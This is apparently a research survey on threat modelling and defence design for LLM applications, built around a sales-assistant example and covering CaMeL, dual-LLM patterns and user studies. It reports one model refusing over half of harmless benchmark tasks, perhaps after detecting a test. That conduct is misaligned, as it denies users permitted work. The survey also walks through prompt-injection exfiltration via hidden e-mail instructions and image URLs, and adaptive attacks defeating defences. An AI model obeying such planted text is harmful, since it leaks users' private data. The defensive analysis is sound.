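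### Who receives the output

The trust rule allows the application to show text to the salesperson at every level of $T$, yet the answer page can leak the department's prices. The rule covers only what a source can trigger, so the reviewer also needs a confidentiality test for leaks: everyone who receives an output must be entitled to all the data that the prompt may contain.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, a command-line environment for agents, use a version based on sets of readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read something derived from both. Write $R(s)$ for the people entitled to read source $s$, and $A(o)$ for the people who receive output $o$. The output passes if

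$$A(o) \subseteq \bigcap_{s \in S} R(s)$$

The whole sales department may read the shared documents, but only the salesperson may read the mailbox, so only the salesperson may read both. The e-mail tool fails because it can write to anybody. The Python runner also fails because the server in this example can open connections to the internet.

Remote images fail because loading one can send data to an attacker. Suppose an attacker sends the salesperson an e-mail with a hidden instruction for the model to end every answer with an image and put Hartmann's discount in the image's web address. The model does so, the application code passes the answer to the page, and the browser automatically requests the image. The request carries the whole address, including the discount, to the attacker's web server, where the attacker reads it in the server's records. The image can be a single transparent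 pixel, so the salesperson may see nothing odd. The recipients of an answer therefore include the operator of any web server named in it. Brauchler describes a 2023 leak of this kind from Google's chatbot Bard, in which a malicious document got the model to append the chat history to an image address.

A reviewer could also have caught this with the trust rule by treating the loading of a remote image as sending a message, but only if they already knew that displaying the image sends data. Listing the recipients of each output is more likely to reveal the problem.

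The log fails the test even without an attacker, because it contains every prompt, including messages and price lists that the IT operations staff aren't allowed to open in their original locations. A log that only the salesperson could read would pass the test but would be little use to anyone investigating an attack. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially the model's full input and output. To resolve this conflict, the company has to decide who needs the log and how much of each prompt it should keep.

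### Two quick tests

Two popular tests are quicker than filling in levels and reader sets, because each needs only three yes-or-no answers. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Willison counts loading an image and providing a link that the user clicks as external communication.

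Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on the trifecta and widens it. Its three properties are [A] processing untrustworthy inputs, [B] having access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] changing state or communicating externally. An agent should have at most two of these within one session, and an agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. In Meta's example, an e-mail assistant can meet the rule by accepting mail only from trustworthy senders, by having no access to anything sensitive, or by writing only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

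Applied to three versions of the sales assistant, the tests come apart:

| Design | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Flagged by the trust rule | Fails the confidentiality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | All three | All three | E-mail, Python | E-mail, Python, images, log |
| No outside e-mail, and the team counts colleagues' documents as trustworthy | Two of three | Two of three | E-mail, Python | E-mail, Python, images, log |
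| No e-mail tool, no remote images, no internet access for the Python runner | Two of three | All three | Python | Log |

The bottom row shows the main difference between the quick tests. When the system has no way to send data out, a stranger can no longer steal the price list by e-mail, but can still use an e-mail to make the Python runner delete it. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft, and welcomes the Rule of Two because it includes changes of state.

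Both quick tests pass the middle design, even though a dishonest colleague can still send e-mail as the salesperson. This happens because the tests treat each input as either trusted or untrusted, and many teams would treat their own department as trusted. The graded levels distinguish a colleague from the salesperson. Neither quick test catches the risk that IT staff will read too much in the log, which exists in all three designs, because the staff are neither an untrusted input nor an external destination.

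The quick tests also assess a whole agent or session. They show that the combination is dangerous, while the trust rule identifies the e-mail tool and the Python runner as the dangerous components. The quick tests may give all the detail a team can use when it first discusses an idea and has no list of tools yet. Meta does not present its rule as sufficient. A design can satisfy the rule and still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it, and the rule does not replace least privilege.

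### Where the method goes wrong

The calculation is correct only if the team is right about who can write to each source. The shared documents received a 1 because colleagues edit them, but sales departments also save tenders, order forms and specifications that customers send. If one salesperson saves Hartmann's PDF in the shared folder, the folder contains text written by an outsider, and its level is 0. Cutting off outside e-mail then leaves $T$ at 0, and the middle column of the calculation above is wrong. The access settings would not reveal this, because they list who can save a file, not who wrote its contents. The reviewer would have to ask a salesperson what is in the folder.

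Sometimes nobody knows who writes to a source. *APPA* (2026), a system for enforcing such labels in agents, marks results from unlabelled tools as "unknown" instead of assuming a default. This is a good habit on paper too, because readers of a table can't tell a guessed 1 from a checked one, but they can see that an "unknown" still needs an answer.

Omitted flows do more damage because the reviewer never assigns them a level. In flow 5 above, the runner returns the result of a calculation, but a Python program can also read and return the contents of the server's disk, including stored passwords for other systems. The disk is then a source that only administrators may read. Its reader set has nobody in common with that of the salesperson's mailbox, so even a plain-text answer without images, which looked safe when this flow was missing, fails the confidentiality test.

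Brauchler suggests finding such gaps with a matrix that lists every source of the model's input along one side and every consumer of its output along the other. For each cell, the reviewer works out what an attacker who controls the source could do through that consumer. This should reveal forgotten connections between known parts, but it will miss any part that nobody listed, such as the server's disk.

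Coarse trust levels make the formula too permissive in some cases and too strict in others. On the scale used here, an administrator outranks the salesperson, so the formula would let text written by an administrator trigger e-mail in the salesperson's name, which the company never intended. Two people often have different rights without either having more. Costa and colleagues allow for this by arranging labels in a lattice, an ordering in which some labels are not comparable, and combining them with an operation that generalises the minimum. At the bottom of the scale, a customer of twenty years and a spammer both get 0. Splitting that level helps only if the application can tell the two apart, and a message from the customer's address may come from someone who has broken into the account.

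The formula also assigns one level to the entire prompt. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, choosing what to label separately is an open difficulty.

A stricter reading does not help much, because the method already flags a lot. Almost any useful assistant reads something that an outsider wrote. $T$ is then 0, and the rule flags every function that strangers may not use, from changing a calendar entry to running code on the server. The confidentiality test is even more restrictive. Hartmann is not entitled to see the salesperson's mailbox, so the assistant could never send Hartmann a quote, even though the salesperson wanted it to do that.

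Established systems for controlling information flow handle this through approved exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two kinds. Declassification releases specified sensitive information, and endorsement lets chosen untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. Kim and colleagues also describe a looser policy that requires an action to pass either the trust rule or the confidentiality test. Data can then go to people outside the reader set if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. The quote for Hartmann fails even this looser policy because Hartmann's own e-mail about the new order is in the prompt, so somebody would have to approve sending it.

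According to Anthropic figures cited by Kim and colleagues, users of Anthropic's programming agent approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. More precise tracking reduces the number of requests. On Kim and colleagues' 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that requested approval whenever it could not guarantee safety, but task completion fell by 7.9 percentage points. Flowsh gets this precision by observing which files a program opens. A reviewer at the design stage has no program to observe, and so will flag more than such a system would block.

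The rule ignores how rarely injections now succeed. $T$ is 0 whether an attack works every second time or once in ten thousand. This is arguably too pessimistic for a function that can do little harm, where a team may sensibly accept the risk. For the Python runner, however, one success could be enough, and measured success rates have misled people before. Willison reports on an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, who attacked 12 published defences. Most of these had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to the defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Newer models resist better, but a design that relies on a low success rate depends on correct assumptions about the attackers as well as the model.

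The reviewer therefore has to rank the flags by the harm behind them, which the levels cannot do. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) starts from the attacker's goals. It applies STRIDE to each element in a diagram of a healthcare assistant with eight security boundaries, then joins the threats into one tree for each goal, such as leaking patient records. Each path through a tree begins with the conditions that must hold before the attack can start, then covers the attack itself. The paper scores how easy each step would be and finds that many threats converge on a few dominant paths with shared choke points. For threats with no recorded vulnerability, the scores rest on the authors' assumptions, so the exact ranking is less certain than the general pattern.

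The same technique shortens the list for the sales assistant. Suppose the attacker wants the price list. Planted text can enter through an e-mail or a shared document, and the prices can leave through the e-mail tool, an image address or a connection that a Python program opens. Two ways in and three ways out make six paths. In the four that end in an e-mail or an image, the application code handles the address, so it could check where the data is going. The other two run through the Python runner, and the application code cannot reliably predict from a program's text what it will do.

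## The alternatives open to a team before it builds

Threat modelling flagged four parts of the sales assistant: the Python runner, the e-mail tool, the remote images and the log. Before the assistant is built, the team can remove or restrict any of these parts, or change what surrounds them. Most of these choices take something away from the salespeople or from the staff who run the system.

One option is to leave out the language model. Hamiel (2023), in *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design*, proposes three steps, "Refrain, Restrict, Trap". Refraining means not using a model, either in the whole application or in one function. Only leaving it out entirely removes the risk of prompt injection. Restricting means limiting the model's permissions, its exposure to untrusted data and its freedom to act without supervision. Trapping means applying rules to the text that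 enters and leaves the model. Hamiel suggests that a team decide whether to refrain by asking what harm a failure or manipulation would cause, what the model lets the team do that it could not do before, and what the model does better than other methods.

The request about Hartmann's discount, like the parental-leave request, may not need a model. If the company records past discounts in its sales database, ordinary code behind a simple form can look up last year's figure, apply it to the new order and fill in a quote template. Less regular requests are harder to handle with ordinary code. For example, a salesperson who wants to know which customers have complained about late deliveries since the summer needs a tool that can interpret e-mails.

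### Options for the four flagged parts

For the Python runner, the safest change is a fixed set of functions. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems before they go into production, advises against passing a model's output to commands such as `exec` and `eval`, which run any text they receive as a program. The application should instead identify the requested operation and match it to a function that the developers have explicitly permitted. The sales assistant might have functions to apply a discount, total an order and convert a currency. Planted text could then trigger an unwanted multiplication. The company would let a stranger do that, so the function's trust requirement drops from 3 to 0. The assistant becomes less flexible, because a salesperson who wants Hartmann's orders broken down by month has to wait until someone writes that function.

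The team could keep the flexibility of generated code by running it in a sandbox that receives only the figures for the calculation and has no internet connection or access to the server's disk. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar assistant that writes Python to analyse database results, and concludes that a sandbox does not make it less useful. The paper adds that an attacker could still explore the sandbox and extract information through the analysis itself. The team should therefore trust a program's result no more than the e-mail that may have influenced it.

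The team can limit the e-mail tool to drafts. The model writes the text, application code opens it in an ordinary mail window, and nothing goes out until the salesperson clicks "send". The click happens outside the model, so no text in the prompt can trigger it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a small burden on a desktop computer and a much larger one in a voice interface. They advise against skipping the check for colleagues' addresses, because an attacker could plant a message asking a colleague to approve something or ignore an alert. Even a careful reader may miss data hidden in non-printing characters.

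Application code can reduce what the salesperson has to check. It can strip non-printing characters and take Hartmann's address from the customer database instead of from the model. The assistant then can't write to new contacts until someone has added them to the database, and it can't send follow-ups overnight.

Remote images are the easiest problem to fix. NVIDIA recommends a content security policy, which lists the sites a page may load images from. If the policy allows only the company's own picture server, the browser will not send Hartmann's discount to an attacker's server in an image address. Salespeople will no longer see pictures from other sites, but few will miss them.

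Links need separate treatment because clicking one can send data out in the same way. The page can show the full address before it opens a link, or leave the link inactive so the user has to copy it. NVIDIA also suggests stripping formatting and web addresses from the model's output and, as a last resort, banning active content completely. That ban would also remove useful links to the source documents.

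The log can omit the text itself and record only who asked, when, which messages and documents the code added to the prompt, which tool ran and who received the result. The IT staff could then no longer read customers' mail in the log, and the salespeople would notice no difference. Investigations would be harder, though. Investigators could see that a certain message preceded a suspicious e-mail, but they would need permission to open the original, and someone may have deleted or edited it by then. A compromise is to keep the full text for a month in a separate store that two named people can open.

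### Dividing reading from acting

These changes limit the damage from individual parts, but one model still reads untrusted text and chooses the tools. NCC Group describes three designs that divide the work. It says they have proved effective in real deployments but gives no figures.

The first design, the gatekeeper, uses one model to deal with the user and another to deal with untrusted data. Suppose the salesperson asks for a summary of Hartmann's latest e-mail:

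1. The user-facing model, which can call sensitive functions, outputs a request for a summary.
2. Application code passes the e-mail to a data-facing model that has no sensitive functions.
3. The data-facing model returns a summary, and the code shows it to the salesperson.
4. In the user-facing model's record of the conversation, the code replaces the summary with a placeholder.

Both can be instances of the same model, as long as they have different functions. A planted instruction can falsify the summary but cannot cause anything to be sent. The weak point is the user-facing model. If an attacker's text reaches it by any route, such as a summary that the code failed to mask, the design protects no better than a single model with all the tools. The placeholder also makes conversation clumsier. If the salesperson says "agree to the second point", the user-facing model cannot see what that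 point was.

An orchestration tree extends the division to many tasks. An orchestrator reads the user's request and a list of recently used parts, then passes the task to a "leaf", a model instance with one purpose and only the functions it needs. The orchestrator never receives the leaf's output. If choosing a leaf requires more information, such as a service description, an intermediate "branch" can read it and choose among its own leaves. A compromised branch endangers only its own part of the tree, but an attacker who can influence the orchestrator can reach every leaf.

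The tree's other weakness is that leaves often need one another's results. In the Hartmann example, one leaf finds the discount and another drafts the quote. If the first passes on free text, it may pass on an injection too. NCC Group recommends converting the result to a safe type, in this case a number. Application code would check that the result is a percentage within a sensible range and forward only that. Ordinary code has to make this check because the same injection could manipulate a model doing it. An attacker could still falsify the percentage but could not hide an instruction in it.

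In a state machine, the application is always in one of several states, each with a few functions. The salesperson begins in general conversation. A request for a quote moves the application into a quoting state, which can look up prices and prepare drafts but cannot edit the shared documents. The designer then has to stop planted text from causing harmful moves between states. NCC Group gives three ways to do this:

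- Only the user's own words can change the state.
- Outside text can change the state, but each sensitive state starts without the earlier output and needs new input from the user before it acts.
- Each state works as an orchestrator with its own tree.

State machines become hard to debug as they grow. They can also frustrate users, who cannot see which state they are in or why the assistant can't do something it did a minute ago. NCC Group recommends them mainly for products with fixed, well-known routines.

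### Six patterns and what they resist

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer a more systematic set of six design patterns. All six apply the idea behind the trust rule, that untrusted text must not trigger harmful actions, some more strictly than others.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results | A malicious request can select the wrong permitted action |
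| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no; code or another model combines the values | Falsify the value for its own document |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools never reads outside data; a model without tools reads it and stores the results in variables that the first can pass on but not open | Falsify what a variable contains |
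| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance; the program calls the tools and uses models without tools to process text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt after using it to choose an action | Influence that first choice |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues claim "provable resistance to prompt injection", but the claim covers only the actions that untrusted text can trigger, not the truth of the output. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Under plan-then-execute, an injection in the calendar cannot add a second e-mail, but it can change what the e-mail to the boss says.

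A fixed list of tools also does not guarantee safety if the tools are powerful. In the paper's example, a file assistant's plan contains only a search command and a move command, but an injection could still make it find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. Most of the patterns leave the user's own prompt unprotected, and users sometimes paste in text from a website without realizing it is malicious.

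Beurer-Kellner and colleagues limit their claim to agents built for a particular application. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees. Their evidence is an analysis of ten example applications, reasoning about the usefulness and security of each design without measuring either. This is a sound way to show which attack paths a design closes, but not whether programmers will implement the design correctly or how many tasks the finished assistant will complete.

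In a rough dual LLM design for the sales assistant, the model with tools plans the quote from the salesperson's request, and the model without tools reads Hartmann's e-mail and stores the order quantity in a variable. Hartmann can still influence the quantity, which is harmless because customers are entitled to say how much they want. But last year's discount should come from the company's own records, because Hartmann could invent a better one in the e-mail. The pattern does not determine where the discount comes from, so a reviewer who checks only that the two models are separate could miss this problem.

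### How many tasks the protected agents complete

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, implements code-then-execute. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain how it works in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). A privileged model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program. A quarantined model processes outside text when the program needs it. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can check a security policy before every tool call.

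Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with an orchestrating agent that delegates work to two to four specialised agents, each protected by CaMeL. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as e-mail, banking and travel, and 949 attacked runs for each model and configuration.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
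|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's figures look low because it refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it detected a security test. On the 45 tasks it did not refuse, completion fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

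With CaMeL, GPT-4.1 completed about half as many tasks, while GPT-5.5 lost less than a sixth of its completed tasks. GPT-5.5 had already resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, so its 13-percentage-point drop in task completion brought no measured security gain. CaMeL could still protect it against stronger attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and that every frontier model tested in a large red-teaming exercise was vulnerable to some adaptive attack.

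Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL's model has to write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that opens a document and finds that it needs a second one can fetch it, but CaMeL can follow only the steps already in the program.

The few attacks that still succeeded passed from one protected agent to another. One agent copied text from a website into its instruction to a second agent, which treated the whole instruction as coming from its user. Two components that are safe separately may therefore be unsafe when one gives the other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped these attacks by sending instructions and data through separate channels, but GPT-5.5's completion rate then fell to 66.0%.

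CaMeL's security policies were switched off in all these runs, so the figures cover only its protection of the sequence of actions. Policies can also stop data from reaching the wrong person, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching them on halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes. They also found gaps in its tracking. For instance, a program can reveal that a balance exceeds a threshold by leaving a variable unchanged, and CaMeL misses this because it labels only changes that happen. Their own agent runs on an interpreter with machine-checked security proofs. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

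Other comparisons from 2026 agree that CaMeL is secure but differ on how much it reduces task completion. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against an attacker who adapts to each one. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system itself. The model used and the way the evaluators connected CaMeL to the benchmark may explain part of the difference from the results above.

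When they block an action, some newer systems try to offer the agent a permitted way to continue. *APPA* reports that none of 720 attempted attacks succeeded in tests of one such system, which completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks. Matched control runs with open policies completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen lose more performance, because they can't know in advance what will appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the same separation to such agents, and the stronger models kept at most 57% of their performance. An attacker could also use a fake button to steer an agent onto a harmful branch of its own plan.

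The system's layout also affects how much is lost by enforcing information-flow control. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) models agents as networks, without running a language model, and finds that the loss grows with the number of tool calls a task needs. Confining sensitive tools to particular agents reduces the loss. For the sales assistant, this suggests putting the e-mail tool in a small agent of its own, a change that takes a few minutes on a diagram.

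### Why options close

Each option depends on decisions that other people have not yet built on. Once salespeople, suppliers and other programs rely on the risky part, changing it means changing their work too. Measuring the added cost would require project records, but a team can identify which decisions cause it.

Features are probably the hardest thing to take back once a team has promised them. Ma and colleagues sort users' requests by how much they leave to outside text. A request to change an address to a given street leaves nothing open. A request to pay the bill in a file takes the amount and the recipient from that file. A request to do all the tasks on a to-do list leaves the actions themselves to whoever wrote the list. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request specified everything and 87.5% when it left the actions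 open.

A company that advertises an assistant that "deals with your inbox" has promised the kind of task most exposed to attack, because the sender of an email has to be able to determine what the assistant does. A design that fixes the assistant's actions before it reads the mail therefore cannot deliver the feature. Few customers would complain if the company promised an assistant that "drafts replies to your inbox" instead before launch, but the same change after launch would look like a broken promise.

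Access to data creates a similar conflict. NVIDIA describes a RAG store that contains a user's e-mails, so any outsider can add text to it by e-mailing the user. Restricting who can add content would reduce the risk, but users want the feature to summarize the day's mail, which includes messages from outsiders.

NVIDIA therefore suggests other remedies. The application could keep external e-mail as a separate source, or let users exclude it. For shared documents, users could choose between their own files, files by people in their organisation and all files. A company can also designate an authoritative collection for a subject such as personnel policy and control it more tightly. Most of these remedies need an index that records who wrote each passage. A team can easily plan for that at the start, but if it has already indexed three years of documents without recording their authors, it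 has to rebuild the index, and nobody may remember where some of the text came from.

The choice of supplier can also rule out some designs. Some suppliers offer a complete agent service that reads the data, chooses the tools and calls them. The gatekeeper and dual LLM designs require control over what each model instance sees, which such a service may not allow. The team would then have to leave the service or give up the design.

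Interfaces are a weaker case. If the company's order system comes to depend on free-form output from the Python runner, replacing the runner with fixed functions will break the order system. But not every change to an interface is hard. CaMeL needs a precise description of what each tool returns, because the model writes its program without seeing any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both of their benchmarks and considered it a modest, one-time job.

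Some options remain almost fully open after release. A team can still add a content security policy for images, and it can change the log format fairly easily unless another program reads the log. The argument for early review is therefore stronger for the e-mail tool and the choice of data than for the images and the log.

### Guardrails and confirmation as late remedies

A team with no architectural options left can still filter the model's input or show the user a confirmation box. Both are attractive late in a project because neither requires a new architecture.

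Guardrails stop many known attacks but fail against determined attackers who adapt to them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that filters make attacks harder but guarantee nothing. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, several filters that performed very well against a fixed set of attacks became much weaker when the attacker could learn from failures. Two filters also reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. Hamiel likewise warns that heavy-handed trapping can drive users away.

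User confirmation depends on people noticing that something is wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested this with 303 participants, most of whom used language models daily or frequently. Each participant completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering e-mail, with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards, participants described anything unusual they had noticed.

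With a single warning at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong and 2.7% correctly identified the deception. When an alert interrupted them at the suspicious output, the figures rose to 25.0% and 17.2%. The exact effect is uncertain because the paper reports about 100 people per group in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. Participants also had no money or customers of their own at stake. Still, most people were deceived even with the most intrusive warning, which required the system to identify the suspicious output.

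Alerts helped most when people could check the result easily. With alerts, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task. In the e-mail task, where the agent leaked information in a reply and then deleted the evidence, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing alerts, apparently because they took them as a sign of a well-made system.

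Li and colleagues tested warnings, not a screen that asks the user to approve a particular message, so their percentages do not apply directly to the sales assistant. But the results suggest that the two versions of e-mail confirmation will work differently. With a box added late to the existing tool, a busy salesperson would have to check the recipient, wording and figures of a message the model had composed freely. If the team had planned the draft window from the start, the address would come from the customer database and the discount from the company's records, and the salesperson would only have to read the text.

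## Experiments and case studies of threat modelling

A team can redesign a dangerous part only if somebody has noticed it, but few experiments examine how often reviewers do. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) remark in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that few studies analyse how people apply threat modelling in practice. The main experiments concern software without a language model, so they can show how thoroughly people work through a diagram, how long it takes and whether experience helps, but not whether the same people would think of prompt injection.

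### How much a STRIDE analysis finds

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) say their study, *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, was the first to measure how much effort STRIDE takes and how much it finds. Over three years, 57 final-year master's students in computer science took part. The main results come from the first two years, when 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. They worked from about 50 pages of documents, including architecture diagrams and 30 use cases. The design had no login, logging or encryption yet, so it resembled a plan that an architecture review might receive.

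Each team drew a data-flow diagram, went through a published catalogue of typical threats for each kind of element, and wrote up the threats it considered real. Two of the researchers decided which catalogue entries applied to the system and marked the reports. They counted the correct threats that a team reported (TP), the incorrect ones (FP) and the ones it overlooked (FN), and calculated

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

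Precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36, so about four in five reported threats were correct, but the average team overlooked almost two thirds of the threats it could have found. One team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52.

The average team worked 25.1 hours. It found 1.8 correct threats per hour excluding the time spent writing them up, and 0.9 including it. Teams that worked longer did not find more. All the teams saved time by describing a threat once instead of repeating it for every similar element. Without that shortcut, a diagram with about 14 elements would have produced 214 threats on average. Scandariato and colleagues estimate that a single analyst would need up to seven working days to list them all for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest.

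The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and apparently did not realise how much they had missed. This should worry a company that receives a list of 20 threats, because it cannot tell from the list what is missing. Teams that found the search for threats harder identified more of them. Perhaps they understood the task better, or finding more threats made it feel harder.

The recall figure also depends on the catalogue. A threat counted as correct or overlooked only if it matched a catalogue entry, so missing a kind of threat that the catalogue did not contain could not lower recall. If researchers repeated the experiment on the sales assistant with the same catalogue, a team could overlook prompt injection and still achieve perfect recall.

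The third year of the study gives some evidence that the method improves a design. Four teams wrote requirements for login and access control before their STRIDE analysis and again as part of it. At first, they assumed the system would know who its users were. In the second set, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions and monitoring of suspicious logins. They also realised that the system should prove its identity to customers, to prevent scams. Some of this improvement may have come from spending more time with the system, and Scandariato and colleagues treat the observation as preliminary.

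### Serious threats and security expertise

Precision and recall give trivial and disastrous threats equal weight. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) therefore also recorded how serious each threat was. Fifteen people, including two students who only observed, took part at two automotive firms. At a large maker of trucks and buses, two teams analysed a system for updating a truck's control units from a phone. At a smaller firm that works on autonomous driving, two teams analysed a simulator for testing components.

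In each firm, one team used STRIDE, going through the diagram element by element and ranking the threats at the end. The other used eSTRIDE, a variant Tuma and colleagues devised themselves. An eSTRIDE team first decides which assets matter most and what must not happen to them, such as someone altering the update software. It then follows those assets from source to destination and skips the types of threat that don't affect them.

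| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Driving firm, STRIDE | Driving firm, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Of these, high priority | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The two methods were about equally fast, but the eSTRIDE teams found 23 high-priority threats and the STRIDE teams found only ten. Although the eSTRIDE teams ignored the less important assets, they missed only two of the STRIDE teams' ten threats. This supports the general idea of concentrating on the parts where an attack would do the most harm. It does not test the trust rule, because that rule starts from untrusted text and eSTRIDE starts from valuable assets.

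With only two teams per method, the result could depend heavily on who was in them. The inventors of eSTRIDE also marked the reports, although they consulted the firms' experts about doubtful cases.

Teams that examined the same system produced quite different lists. At the truck maker, the two reports together contained 19 distinct correct threats, six of which appeared in both. At the driving firm, they contained 58, with 14 in both. The methods explain part of the difference, but a company that wants a fuller list might do better to ask a second team than to give the first team more time.

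The two firms also allow a rough comparison of expertise. Most participants at the truck maker had security training or considered themselves security experts, although five of the seven had never attended a threat analysis session. Participants at the driving firm knew their own system well but had little background in security. They listed correct threats about twice as fast as the truck maker's participants, partly because they spent less time discussing whether an attack was feasible.

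Expertise made more difference to judging the threats. At the truck maker, 12 of the 25 correct threats in the two reports were high priority, compared with 21 of 72 at the driving firm. The STRIDE teams also assigned priorities themselves. The experts' priorities matched the researchers' in 73% of cases and the novices' in 32%, and the researchers lowered half of the novices' ratings. A team of novices may therefore produce a useful list of threats but prioritise the wrong ones.

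The novices reported no elevation-of-privilege threats, a category that would include a stranger using an assistant's permissions. Inexperience may not be the only reason, because the firms analysed different systems and the novices had longer sessions. Tuma and colleagues describe the overall effect of expertise as small.

In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) introduced threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city against digital attacks. Staff received one hour of training and then worked through individual sessions. The researchers surveyed them before and after the training, followed up after 30 days and carried out a final analysis after 120 days. They concluded that threat modelling can be valuable to a large organisation. Because the study followed a single organisation over four months, it cannot easily separate the effect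 of the training from other changes in that period. It also concerned the defence of an organisation, not the design of a new application.

Software teams may find the method harder to fit into their work. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier case study in which researchers identified 21 challenges to threat modelling at a company with five agile development projects.

### Whether diagrams help

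Almost every method described so far begins with a data-flow diagram, which takes time to draw. *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a diagram helps. In the experiment, 24 master's students answered six questions about each of two Java applications, such as which service handles authorisation and whether certain connections are encrypted. Every student analysed one application with a diagram and the other without.

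The students scored 6.75 out of 9 on average with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a 41% improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025).

However, the students had the source code in both cases. The diagrams described finished software, with notes about its security mechanisms and links to the relevant lines of code, so students could read some of the answers from them. In a review before coding, a diagram shows only what the team intends, with no code to check it against. Schneider and colleagues also did not ask anyone to find threats. Their result makes it plausible that diagrams help reviewers understand a system, which is only the first step in finding threats.

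*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines a later step, checking an existing list of threats. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that written descriptions of the system and the threats were sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis was complete. A reviewer who receives only a diagram should probably ask for the written descriptions too.

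*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a plan to test diagrams and language model advice side by side, with practitioners checking the threats. The researchers had run a pilot with 41 students when they published the plan.

### Three methods applied to one LLM application

The July 2026 paper by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues is mainly a case study of a real LLM application, which a small or medium-sized company uses to read customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and to generate market reports for each customer. The diagram of the application has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues count three components as LLM-assisted but analyse four processes as such: reading PDFs, processing validated e-mails, preparing customer records and generating reports.

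They looked for threat modelling methods in the research literature as of June 2025. Their search returned 337 papers, and eight of these met their criteria. Only four of the eight dealt with generative AI rather than older kinds of machine learning. From these, they chose three methods:

- The AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework sorts a system into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
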